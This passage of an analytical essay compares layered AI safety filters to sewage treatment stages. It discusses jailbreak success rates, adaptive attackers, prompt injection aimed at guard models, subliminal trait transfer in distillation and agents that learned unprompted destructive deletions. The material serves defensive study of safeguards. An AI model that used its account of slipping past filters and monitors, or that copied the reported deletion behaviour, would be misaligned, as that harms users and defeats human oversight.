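| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

All four ranges overlap, but the three newer designs together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old one, a result this favourable would occur only about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust, but poor evidence for ranking them against each other.

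These calculations treat every query as an independent chance of finding a vulnerability, but one person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea, so the uncertainty is greater than calculated. The differences between the campaigns described earlier add to it. Grading errors could too, since with only two findings, one mistaken grade would change the rate by half.

Anthropic also reports how long people took to find a jailbreak that worked on every question. Four people or teams succeeded against the older classifiers, after an average of 27 hours, and one succeeded against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. This also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break, but the 100 hours is a single observation. A developer would need roughly two million queries against each design to have an 80% chance of clearly detecting a difference as large as the one Anthropic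 measured.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting failures wastes information, because a test the model nearly failed counts the same as one it passed easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful behaviour in response, even if it usually doesn't.

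A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer (its elicitation probability) will almost always look safe in a single test. If a million people send similar queries, about 100 will get the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably as the set gets larger. They could therefore measure the growth in a small set and extrapolate to a larger one, much as hydrologists use decades of river levels to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood.

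The forecasts worked for several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by a model to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. This is a large improvement on the 3 ÷ n rule. A developer with 10,000 test queries could forecast what might happen in 10 million, while a service that handles a billion would need a million test queries.

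Developers might be able to do something similar with filters by measuring how close harmful test items come to getting past the threshold and estimating how many would succeed in a larger set. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling those users will send. A forecast based on last month's prompts could become a poor guide after someone publishes a new jailbreak, just as river records do after someone builds a dam upstream.

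### Checking which filter is running

Every measurement described so far applies to a particular version of a filter, and Yang found that the version can change without warning. One of Yang's judges, Claude Opus 5, was supposed to assess the actions in 112 batches, but the service used the older Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field in the response that named the model. Yang had recorded this field for every call, but many developers might not.

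The substitutions were also uneven. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the test set covering cloud accounts and databases, but 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules. Any comparison of the judge's performance on the two sets would therefore partly reflect the difference between the two models.

Performance can change greatly between versions of a model. Another of Yang's judges, Claude Sonnet 5, missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 when Yang ran the test again. But Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged only four of 379 harmless actions, compared with 76 for Sonnet 4.6. A developer whose service switched from the older model to the newer one without notice would have received fewer complaints about false alarms, while more than four times as many dangerous actions got through.

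Yang attributes most of the difference in misses to the model version, though the test setup also mattered. The model recorded as Opus 4.8 missed 48 dangerous actions in one collection and 72 in another, which used different instructions and delivered the examples differently. A filter is therefore defined by its instructions and settings as well as its model.

If a manufacturer changes a membrane in a way that could affect removal, the federal water rule requires another challenge test. California's validation studies must state in advance which changes would require a new study. An AI developer could likewise record the model, instructions and threshold used for every verdict, and withdraw a filter's credit whenever they don't match a tested version. In Yang's experiment, a judge validated only as Opus 5 would have lost its credit for 45% of the batches.

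Recording the model's name may not be enough. When Yang requested a DeepSeek model under the general name "deepseek-chat", the responses listed it as deepseek-v4-flash. The general name could later point to a different model, and a provider could change a model while keeping its specific name. Running a set of known test items through the filter every day would help with both problems, because it measures what the filter does.

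## Contaminants and harms that no stage was built to find

A filter can catch every known test item and still let through a kind of harm that nobody thought to include in the test. Sewage works have the same problem with chemicals, because engineers designed each stage for pollutants they already knew about.

### Drugs and solvents

Municipal wastewater can contain thousands of chemicals from medicines, household products and industry, according to the National Research Council. Many are present in tiny amounts, and engineers call these micropollutants. A drug at 1 microgram per litre makes up one part in 500,000 of the dissolved solids in medium-strength sewage, so a plant could let all of it through with no visible change in oxygen demand or suspended solids. Some micropollutants are hazardous at that concentration or lower. According to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/3019* (2024),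 monitoring now routinely detects micropollutants in all the Union's waters. The older treatment stages remove some of them, but only as a side effect.

Plants that purify sewage for drinking use stronger treatment, but it also misses some contaminants. Reverse osmosis forces water through a membrane that holds back salts and most dissolved molecules. Acetone, a common solvent, is small and uncharged, so much of it can pass through. Operators of the water-recycling plant in Orange County, California, saw this happen when they traced a rise in organic carbon to acetone. Acetone is not very toxic, but a more dangerous molecule of similar size could pass through too. The National Research Council cites NDMA, the by-product described earlier, as another contaminant found unexpectedly in treated water despite state-of-the-art treatment.

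### Europe's fourth stage

The European directive adds quaternary treatment, a fourth stage after nutrient removal, to deal with micropollutants. This stage is required at plants that treat the waste of at least 150,000 people or the equivalent, and for towns of 10,000 or more that discharge into areas where micropollutants pose a risk. Member states must list those areas by the end of 2030.

| By the end of | Share of large plants that must comply | Share of towns in risk areas that must comply |
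|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 20% | 10% |
| 2036 | no new target | 30% |
| 2039 | 60% | 60% |
| 2045 | 100% | 100% |

To show that the stage works, a plant measures at least six of twelve indicator substances in the water entering and leaving it. Ten of the twelve are medicines, including the painkiller diclofenac and the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. The other two, benzotriazole and a mixture of its close relatives, protect metal from corrosion. Large plants must take samples twice a month. The required removal of 80% is an average over the substances, so a plant can comply while half of some drugs reaches the river:

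Four substances removed by 95% and two by 50%: (4 × 95 + 2 × 50) ÷ 6 = 80%

The directive describes eight of the indicators as "very easily treated" and the other four as substances that can be "easily disposed of". The practice for pathogens is the opposite, since a plant earns credit by removing organisms that resist treatment. Easily removed indicators can show that the fourth stage has broken down, but they provide little evidence about persistent chemicals such as PFAS.

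Producers of human medicines and cosmetics must pay at least 80% of the cost, through schemes that member states must set up by the end of 2028. Each producer's share depends on the quantity and hazard of the substances it sells. The directive justifies this on the grounds that these two sectors are the main sources of the micropollutants that need the extra treatment. PHARMIG, the Austrian drug industry's association, objects in *Abwasserreinigung* (2026) that the pollutants come from many sources and that two sectors shouldn't pay for all of them. The indicator list lends this objection some support because it includes corrosion inhibitors, which are neither medicines nor cosmetics.

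In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to back a pause in the payment rule. *EU lawmakers back wastewater cleanup rules suspension in right-wing alliance* (Weizman and Chiappa, 2026) describes the vote as symbolic. Parliament also asked for a new study of which sectors should pay, according to *EU-Abwasserrichtlinie* (APA-OTS, 2026).

The larger threat to the rule is Poland's case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 3 September 2026 Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the court, proposed annulling both the 80% provision and the annex that names the two sectors, because they may be disproportionate (Rzeczpospolita, *Rzecznik TSUE przyłącza się do zastrzeżeń Polski w sprawie dyrektywy ściekowej*, 2026). Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, reports Kokott's finding that the EU never proved how it arrived at the 80% share, but considers the industry's warnings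 that manufacturing will move abroad hardly more convincing. The opinion doesn't bind the judges (El Español, *No hay base para obligar a las 'pharmas' a pagar el tratamiento*, 2026), whose ruling was still pending in late 2026. If they follow it, cities will still have to build the fourth stage but will need another way to pay for it.

### Chemicals that are not on the list

Nobody can test for thousands of chemicals one by one, so engineers also use measurements that don't identify individual chemicals. The broadest is total organic carbon, the carbon in all the organic molecules in the water. California's limit for direct potable reuse is 0.5 mg per litre, and EPA notes that a plant must measure it continuously and record it at least every 15 minutes. Acetone is 62% carbon by weight, so 0.8 mg of it in a litre would reach the limit by itself, and the monitor would register the rise almost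 at once. California also requires monthly samples for acetone and several other solvents, but each has only about a 1 in 30 chance of catching a spill that lasts a day.

A bulk measure can miss a toxic contaminant because it counts all carbon equally. At the World Health Organization's guideline of 100 nanograms per litre, NDMA contributes about 32 nanograms of carbon per litre, roughly one 15,000th of California's carbon limit. A plant could exceed the guideline many times over with no noticeable change in the reading.

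Indicator chemicals are more specific, each representing a family of substances that behave similarly in treatment. California requires the combined ozone and biological carbon stage to remove at least 90% (1 log) of acetone, formaldehyde, carbamazepine and the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole, which differ widely in size and chemistry. An expert panel advising the state chose indicators with a range of properties so that they could also represent chemicals nobody had yet identified or invented. As the National Research Council notes, this works only if the new chemical's properties fall within that range.

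An effect-based test skips the chemistry and exposes living cells or small organisms to the water. A laboratory can, for example, use cells modified to glow when something activates their oestrogen receptor. The cells respond to any substance with that effect, whether or not it is on a list, and to several substances at once. For chemicals that act in the same way, the simplest model of a mixture is:

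combined dose = C₁ ÷ E₁ + C₂ ÷ E₂ + …

The combined dose is the sum of C/E across all the chemicals, where C is a chemical's concentration and E is the concentration at which it would produce the effect alone. Ten chemicals, each at a tenth of its effective concentration, give a combined dose of 1, which is enough for the effect. A laboratory that checked them separately would report a tenfold safety margin for each one.

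A test for oestrogen will miss a nerve poison, so a laboratory needs several tests and must choose which effects to look for. A positive result also doesn't identify the chemical responsible. Preparing the sample can lose volatile substances such as acetone, which a total organic carbon measurement would have detected. The European directive lists effect-based methods and the study of mixtures as options for member states' risk assessments, but a plant's compliance with the fourth stage depends only on the indicators.

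### Harms outside the written policy

Most learned AI filters also start from a written list, such as Anthropic's classes of permitted and forbidden content. If a harm isn't on the list, the training examples will omit it or label it harmless, and a second filter built from the same list will have the same gap.

Developers could borrow the idea behind indicator chemicals by leaving one listed class of harm out of the filter's training and measuring how much of that class the filter still catches. Repeating this for every class would show how well the filter handles unlisted harms, provided they resemble the classes in the test.

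Some harmful properties may not be visible in any single item. The best-studied example arises when one model's output becomes another model's training data, much as one town's effluent can become part of the next town's water supply. Developers often train a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, a process called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

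### A preference passed on through numbers

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on three small models. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter rejected anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. The researchers trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, and then asked both students for their favourites.

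In one example with Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a Trump-loving teacher. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person checking the numbers for references to pandas would find none.

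The effect varied widely. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and number sequences transmitted them better than chess moves did. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Training also left only about half of Qwen's answers about animals valid, compared with 99% for the control. Ministral 8B showed almost no transfer. The student may also acquire a different trait related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so a developer who tested only for the original trait could miss the change.

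### When the transfer disappears

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) finds that transfer depends mainly on the training method. LoRA, a common way to adapt a model with little computation, leaves the network's original numbers fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. Transfer was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network.

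Subliminal learning also depended on the model's standing instructions. With Qwen's standard instructions in both training and testing, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers at the best rank. When the researchers removed the instructions for testing, the same student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. They found no transfer in Meta's Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. A developer who relied on that fragility would still have to check it for each model and training method.

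Traits transfer most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same original model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that researchers can prevent transfer by removing one direction, a particular pattern in the teacher's activations, while the teacher generates the data. This requires access to the teacher and knowledge of the trait, and a developer who buys a finished dataset may have neither.

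Measuring a whole dataset may help where checks on single items fail. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied data from which earlier researchers had filtered every explicit reference to a teacher model's bias. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the values for clean answers and looked for the topic closest to the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which model was the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't. Like a total organic carbon measurement, it can detect a small shift spread over many items, but it needs a clean sample for comparison.

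### Deletions that the training data never showed

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more dangerous trait than a preference for pandas, in agents that manage files and accounts. They trained a teacher to delete things and had it write 400 plans for tasks that required no deletion. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge". Students trained on the remaining plans then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

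The researchers also trained two control students. One had a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other had a teacher trained on the deletion tasks with every destructive action changed to a reversible one.

| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Ended with something destroyed, actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.4% |
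| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls matter because training on terse plans made agents commit to an action sooner, whatever the teacher's trait, so some of the 35.5% has nothing to do with deletion. Most of this effect disappeared once agents could investigate before acting, but the deleting teacher's students still destroyed things three times as often as the reversible-action control. Results varied widely between runs, and the three students behind the 35.5% average scored 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Students still mostly followed explicit instructions, and they nearly always obeyed when a task prohibited destruction.

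These agents were versions of Llama 3.1, a model in which Nief and colleagues found no transfer through numbers. The plans also had more distinguishing features than the numbers did. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the deleting teacher's plans from the original model's by their style. But style can't explain the extra deletions, because the control teachers wrote in the same style.

Dang and colleagues added a language model to check each plan for any hint of destruction. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average transfer did not fall. They suggest that the original filter might itself carry the signal. That filter had discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, so which tasks survived could reflect the teacher's habits even if every surviving plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models showed transfer even when the filter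 kept most of the data.

A more direct check is to train a trial student model on the data and test how it behaves, much as chemists oxidise a sample to reveal hidden PFAS precursors. As with the glowing cells, someone must first decide what behaviour to look for. For example, a test of what an agent plans to do with suspicious files would not show which politician it favours.

### Answers that matter together

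Users can also combine answers that are each acceptable. For chemicals with the same effect, an engineer can add the doses. Information often doesn't work that way, because its value depends on what the person already has. Suppose that a four-digit combination lock jams after three wrong guesses:

| Digits known | Combinations left | Chance of opening the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
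| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |

Suppose an AI reveals a four-digit code one digit at a time, in separate answers, to someone who has three guesses. The first digit raises the chance of guessing the code by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the last raises it by 70 points. A filter that judged each answer separately would have no reason to treat them differently. Ten small doses of a poison can be dangerous together, but learning the same digit ten times is no more useful than learning it once. A river also dilutes a pollutant over time and distance, while a fact is just as useful a month later.

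A filter that checks whole conversations will catch some harmful combinations of information, and account monitoring such as OpenAI's can connect several conversations. Neither covers what a person learned from a textbook or another company's model. Blocking every piece that could contribute to harm is a poor solution, because most people who ask for one piece have an ordinary reason and will never assemble the rest.

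### Measuring help to novices

The closest AI equivalent of an effect-based water test is a controlled trial with people. Researchers randomly assign novices to work on a difficult task with or without a model and compare how many succeed. The result reflects the combined effect of all the model's outputs over days or weeks, including combinations that are not on any list of known harms.

In one such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with access either to language models or only to the internet. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers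 estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is therefore consistent with models slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. With so few people completing the workflow, a trial would need about 320 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. A test on cells in a dish can give a result within days, but a trial like this takes months to run and analyse, by which time developers may have released another model.

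The trial also did not measure what filters contribute. That would require a third group using the same model with its filters on, to show how much of any benefit the filters removed. For safety, the tasks would have to be harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, which a good filter should let through. The developer would first have to retrain the filter to treat them as forbidden, so the trial would test a slightly different filter from the one in use.

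## Inputs that change in response to the filters

Sewage varies with the weather, the season and the time of day, but not in response to the plant that treats it. Residents don't change what they flush when an operator adds more chlorine. Some users of AI systems, called adaptive attackers, do change their inputs in response to the filters. They reword a blocked request, notice which version gets further and build on it.

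### What a miss rate depends on

If a plant always receives the same mix of microbes, the share of microbes a stage removes depends only on the stage and its settings. Likewise, an AI filter's miss rate on a fixed set of prompts depends only on the filter, so a developer who reruns the test should get much the same result. But a filter has no single miss rate against an adaptive attacker, because the attacker chooses the prompts.

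Researchers have to specify the attacker as well as the filter. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests protections for AI agents that browse the web, specifies what the attacker can alter, what feedback they get from the protected agent and how many rounds they have to improve an attack (up to ten). In a separate test, the attacker can't query the target and has to reuse attacks prepared against another agent. A miss rate measured under one of these conditions may be badly wrong under the other.

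The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 6.7%:

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ = 0.50

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Log reduction |
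|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 97% | 0.01 |

The same safeguards could thus be credited with a reduction of more than 1 log or almost none. Real attempts aren't independent, so the last row is only a rough guide. Attackers who learn from their failures will succeed more often than it indicates, while a particular attacker may never succeed with some requests, however often they try. Unlike an attacker, a bacterium usually passes through a treatment plant only once.

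Many defences that scored well on fixed tests have failed adaptive ones, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that fixed tests alone are not enough to show that a defence is robust.

### Effort as a measure of strength

A developer can instead report how many hours, queries or dollars it takes to get past the filters. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools. Anthropic's figures for the hours its red-teamers needed are an example. This measure doesn't depend on a fixed set of prompts, and a developer can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain.

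How well filters hold up depends on who is trying to get past them and what they know, as the tests of GPT-5.6 illustrate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak it found, the model completed 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83% when OpenAI turned blocking off. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the 10% figure fell to zero.

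Yet the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the exact wording of the policy, the monitoring model's reasoning, and the classifiers' labels in real time. Outside attackers have none of this access, so equally skilled ones would probably need longer, but nobody has measured how much longer. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

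Testers' effort is a weaker guide to what will happen after release. Suppose expert testers need 1,000 hours on average to get past a set of filters, and every hour has the same chance of success. If five testers spend 100 hours each, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them succeeds, so the developer may well see no failure. If 10,000 users as skilled as the testers then spend an hour each, they will get through about ten times. Most users are less skilled, which lowers that number, but some are experts, and better AI tools can make everyone's hours more productive.

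Finding a jailbreak also takes more effort than reusing one, since others can copy it in minutes once it is published. The public's protection then depends on how quickly the developer repairs the filters. If a new universal jailbreak appears every 30 days and the developer takes three days to notice and fix it, the filters can be bypassed a tenth of the time. By the earlier arithmetic on outages, that limits them to 1 log even if harmful requests arrive evenly. Attackers would probably concentrate their requests in those three days, which would reduce the protection further. Developers could therefore usefully publish their repair times alongside the hours their testers needed to find a jailbreak.

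### Factories and microbes that adapt

Sewage isn't entirely passive, because factories decide what goes into it. An indictment unsealed in September 2025 accuses two former supervisors at a Nashville waste treatment company of directing employees to bypass treatment and send inadequately treated wastewater into the city's sewers, and of tampering with a sampling device the city had installed to monitor the company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Plant Supervisors Indicted for Discharging Wastes to Nashville Sewer System* (2025). In August, the company had pleaded guilty to charges relating to the discharges. Tampering with a sampler improves the readings without changing the waste, so a city that relied on the sampler alone could have concluded that its controls were working.

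Microbes adapt too, though more slowly. *Hospital sewers may be breeding grounds for dangerous superbugs, study finds* (Rudy, 2026) reports a Swedish finding that hospital wastewater promotes the growth of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Breaking down the antibiotics may not stop this. Water Online's *Antibiotics Drive Resistance In Waterways* describes research which found that antibiotics continue to drive resistance after treatment plants have broken them down. This is another case of a by-product causing problems after a conversion that appeared to succeed.

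These bacteria are adapting to the drugs, however, and resistance to an antibiotic may not help a bacterium survive ultraviolet light or avoid removal in a settling tank. Evolution also has no aim, and bacteria that happen to survive simply leave more descendants. A resistant population can take years to build up, which gives engineers time to repeat their validation tests. A person who is refused can try something different within a minute and tell thousands of others what worked.

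### Pass through and interference

The US *General Pretreatment Regulations for Existing and New Sources of Pollution* (eCFR) distinguish two ways a discharge can defeat a sewage plant, which they call "pass through" and "interference". In pass through, the plant fails to remove a pollutant, which leaves in amounts that cause the plant to violate its discharge permit. Interference damages the plant's ability to remove other pollutants. It occurs when a discharge disrupts the plant or its handling of sludge, and thereby causes a permit violation or prevents the lawful use or disposal of the sludge.

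The pollutant that exceeds its permit limit can therefore be different from the one the factory discharged. EPA's *Guidance Manual for Preventing Interference at POTWs* (1987), written for publicly owned treatment works, gives the example of a toxic discharge that inhibits treatment, so that the plant exceeds its limit on oxygen demand. An operator who looked only for a source of extra oxygen demand could miss the toxic discharge.

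Both definitions depend on the permit. A chemical that leaves a plant unchanged doesn't legally count as pass through unless it violates a permit requirement. The discharge must also be a cause of the violation, so a factory isn't liable under these terms when the plant's poor operation is the only cause.

### The poisoned digester at Hopewell

A pesticide called Kepone did both kinds of damage in Hopewell, Virginia. A small company, Life Science Products, began making it in a converted petrol station in February 1974. Within about a month, the digester at the city's sewage works, a tank where bacteria break down waste, had stopped working. According to Bacigal and Bacigal's *Criminal Prosecutions in Environmental Law*, William Havens, who supervised the sewage works, found that something with an odd smell was killing the bacteria and traced it to the factory.

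Virginia's Water Control Board later suggested a limit equivalent to about a pound of Kepone a day. The company rarely met it, and several times flushed about a thousand pounds at once. It phoned the sewage works before these discharges, but Havens never told it to stop, and said he knew of no right to refuse them.

Huggett's *Kepone and the James River* reports that Kepone also passed through the sewage works with little or no degradation and settled in the riverbed. Virginia restricted fishing in the river for 13 years, lifting the last restrictions in 1988.

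The state had been slow to notice because the waste went into a sewer instead of directly into a river, so neither the company nor the city applied for a discharge permit. The Water Control Board heard about the problem by chance in September 1974, when one of its engineers spoke to the manager of the sewage works (Library of Virginia, 2025). The factory did not close until July 1975, after a doctor sent a sick worker's blood for testing. Investigators identified 76 workers with Kepone poisoning.

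In 1977 Congress required public sewage works to help regulate the factories that use them. The current rules forbid any industrial user to cause pass through or interference, and specifically ban discharges that could explode, corrode the plant or overheat its microbes. Plants with pretreatment programmes must also set local limits suited to their own processes. A factory can defend itself by showing that it had no reason to expect the damage and was within the local limit for the pollutant responsible. If no such limit existed, it must show that its discharge hadn't changed substantially since a time when the plant was regularly meeting its permit.

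Pesticide is an unusual cause of interference. EPA drew on 29 case studies and found that the usual problem was an intermittent discharge of strong but ordinary waste, which overloaded the plant. Such waste commonly comes from bakeries, dairies, breweries and other food businesses. In some cases, industry contributed much less than 5% of the total flow.

Toxic waste also does the most damage when it arrives intermittently, because microbes can adapt to a steady dose. They can do this while the treatment stage is running, whereas a deployed AI filter improves only after somebody notices the attack and the developer retrains it.

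### Text that acts on its judge

A harmful request that no filter recognises is the AI equivalent of pass through. The equivalent of interference is prompt injection directed at a filter, where the text influences the filter that processes it. A guard model processes the text it classifies in much the same way as its own instructions, so text written to influence the model can affect the verdict for reasons unrelated to how harmful the text is.

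A hash list or a simple keyword rule can't follow instructions embedded in the text it checks, though either can miss such text for other reasons. Two guard models that read the same text may both follow them, so this is a possible common-cause failure. That is another reason to combine a language model with a filter of a different kind, as in Yang's pairs of rules and judges.

The comparison fails on how long the damage lasts. The poisoned digester at Hopewell stopped treating everyone's waste, and EPA warns that microbes often need a long time to recover. A guard model normally judges each item with the same network, so text in one item affects only the verdict on that item. One harmful item gets out and the filter continues to check the rest, so the result resembles pass through even though the mechanism resembles interference.

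The effect could last longer if the guard model keeps earlier text in memory during a long task, or if the developer retrains it on contaminated traffic. Similarly, sludge returned to a sewage works' aeration tank can carry toxic metals back long after the factory has stopped discharging them. An attacker could also overload the human reviewers behind a filter with harmless items that look suspicious. This would be more like a bakery's waste, which can overload a treatment plant without poisoning its microbes as a pesticide would.

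### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Pollutants still need to be controlled at the source, even with the most advanced treatment train. EPA notes that California allows direct potable reuse of wastewater only from plants with programmes for industrial pretreatment and source control. For AI, the earliest such control is filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

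O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and others on text with the relevant documents removed. They filtered the text with an escalation cascade, in which a keyword list cleared about 92% of documents and sent the rest to a classifier. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version discarded every document that the keyword list flagged.

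The filtered models did worse on questions about the target knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

These models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and the questions covered harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models could still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied information.

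Filtering training data also largely avoids the problem of adaptation. The filter runs over existing documents, and few of their writers were trying to get past it, so its miss rate can be interpreted in nearly the same way as a treatment plant's. The protection remains even if every output filter fails or someone copies the model and runs it without them.

Filtering the training data makes the model less knowledgeable for legitimate users. The strict filter removed about one document in twelve, probably including a lot of ordinary biology. If a vaccine researcher needed that knowledge, the developer couldn't restore it by changing an account setting, and would have to supply the information separately or maintain a second model.

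### Permits for users

Graded access, in which vetted users get help that others don't, more closely resembles a discharge permit. OpenAI examines an organisation's credentials and intended use for its biology programme, and verifies the identity of individuals and organisations for its cybersecurity programme. Members are still monitored, and the programmes don't give them access to the highest-risk assistance. For Astra, OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders later.

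Graded access keeps working when the output filters fail only if the public uses a different model that lacks the most dangerous abilities. If everyone uses the same model, and only trained refusals and filters keep the public from those abilities, a jailbreak that defeats them also defeats the access rules. Graded access still helps the filters indirectly, because a developer can make them stricter for the public once professionals have another way to get access.

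Vetted users spend time on paperwork and give up some privacy. Those who can't qualify lose more, and they may include students, independent researchers and people in countries that the developer considers high risk. A city issuing discharge permits has an easier task because it can inspect a factory's pipes, while an AI developer has to judge what a person intends to do with knowledge.

Account enforcement works after the fact. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, monitor it more closely, restrict it or ban it. This can still work when a filter misses a harmful item, if something flagged the user's other attempts. If an attack gets past every monitor, the account looks ordinary and OpenAI has no reason to act on it.

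Cities can also act against a particular source. Cheyenne, Wyoming, suspended an industrial wastewater discharge after resistant bacteria were found in waste from the site of a planned Meta data centre, according to *Cheyenne Suspends Industrial Wastewater Discharge Amid Bacterium Discovery at Meta Data Facility* (Walton, 2026). A data centre can't easily reconnect to the sewer under another name, but a banned user of an AI system may be able to open another account.

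OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because it can catch defenders whose work looks like an attack. A business that serves thousands of people through one account could also lose access because of a single customer. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so it can restrict one person without cutting off the rest.

### What attacks cost

It would be a mistake to conclude from all this that layers are useless against someone who adapts. Attackers spend time and money too, and adding a filter can increase what they spend even if it shares many weaknesses with the others. Suppose that one in 100 of an attacker's attempts would get past a single filter. The average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by the share that gets past the whole stack:

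| Second filter | Attempts that get past both | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one that misses exactly the same attempts | 1% | 100 |
| Misses 1%, half of them also missed by the first | 0.5% | 200 |
| Misses 1%, independently of the first | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The misses in the middle row have a correlation of about 0.5. The second filter provides far less protection than an independent one would, but it still doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. These figures assume that the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts. If the system reveals which filter blocked each attempt, the attacker may be able to work on the filters one at a time, and the number of attempts needed to get past two independent filters could fall towards 100 + 100. Developers can avoid this by showing the same message for every block, although innocent users then have less idea what to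 change.

OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if each needed its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker would rise exponentially. This is true only if a failure forces the attacker to start over. With 50 steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing them all without a failure is less than one in a quadrillion. But an attacker who can repeat a failed step would need 100 attempts in total on average, so the effort rises only in proportion to the number of steps.

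Account enforcement can make an attack harder again, because an average of 50 blocked attempts is ample reason to close an account, and the attacker may lose work when it closes. A universal jailbreak makes the attack easier, because the attacker can reuse it at every step. OpenAI therefore concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for a single task.

Filters that make attacks more expensive usually make a system harder for other people to use. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The extra expense may be enough to stop an individual or a small group with little money, but a government's hacking unit could afford far more.

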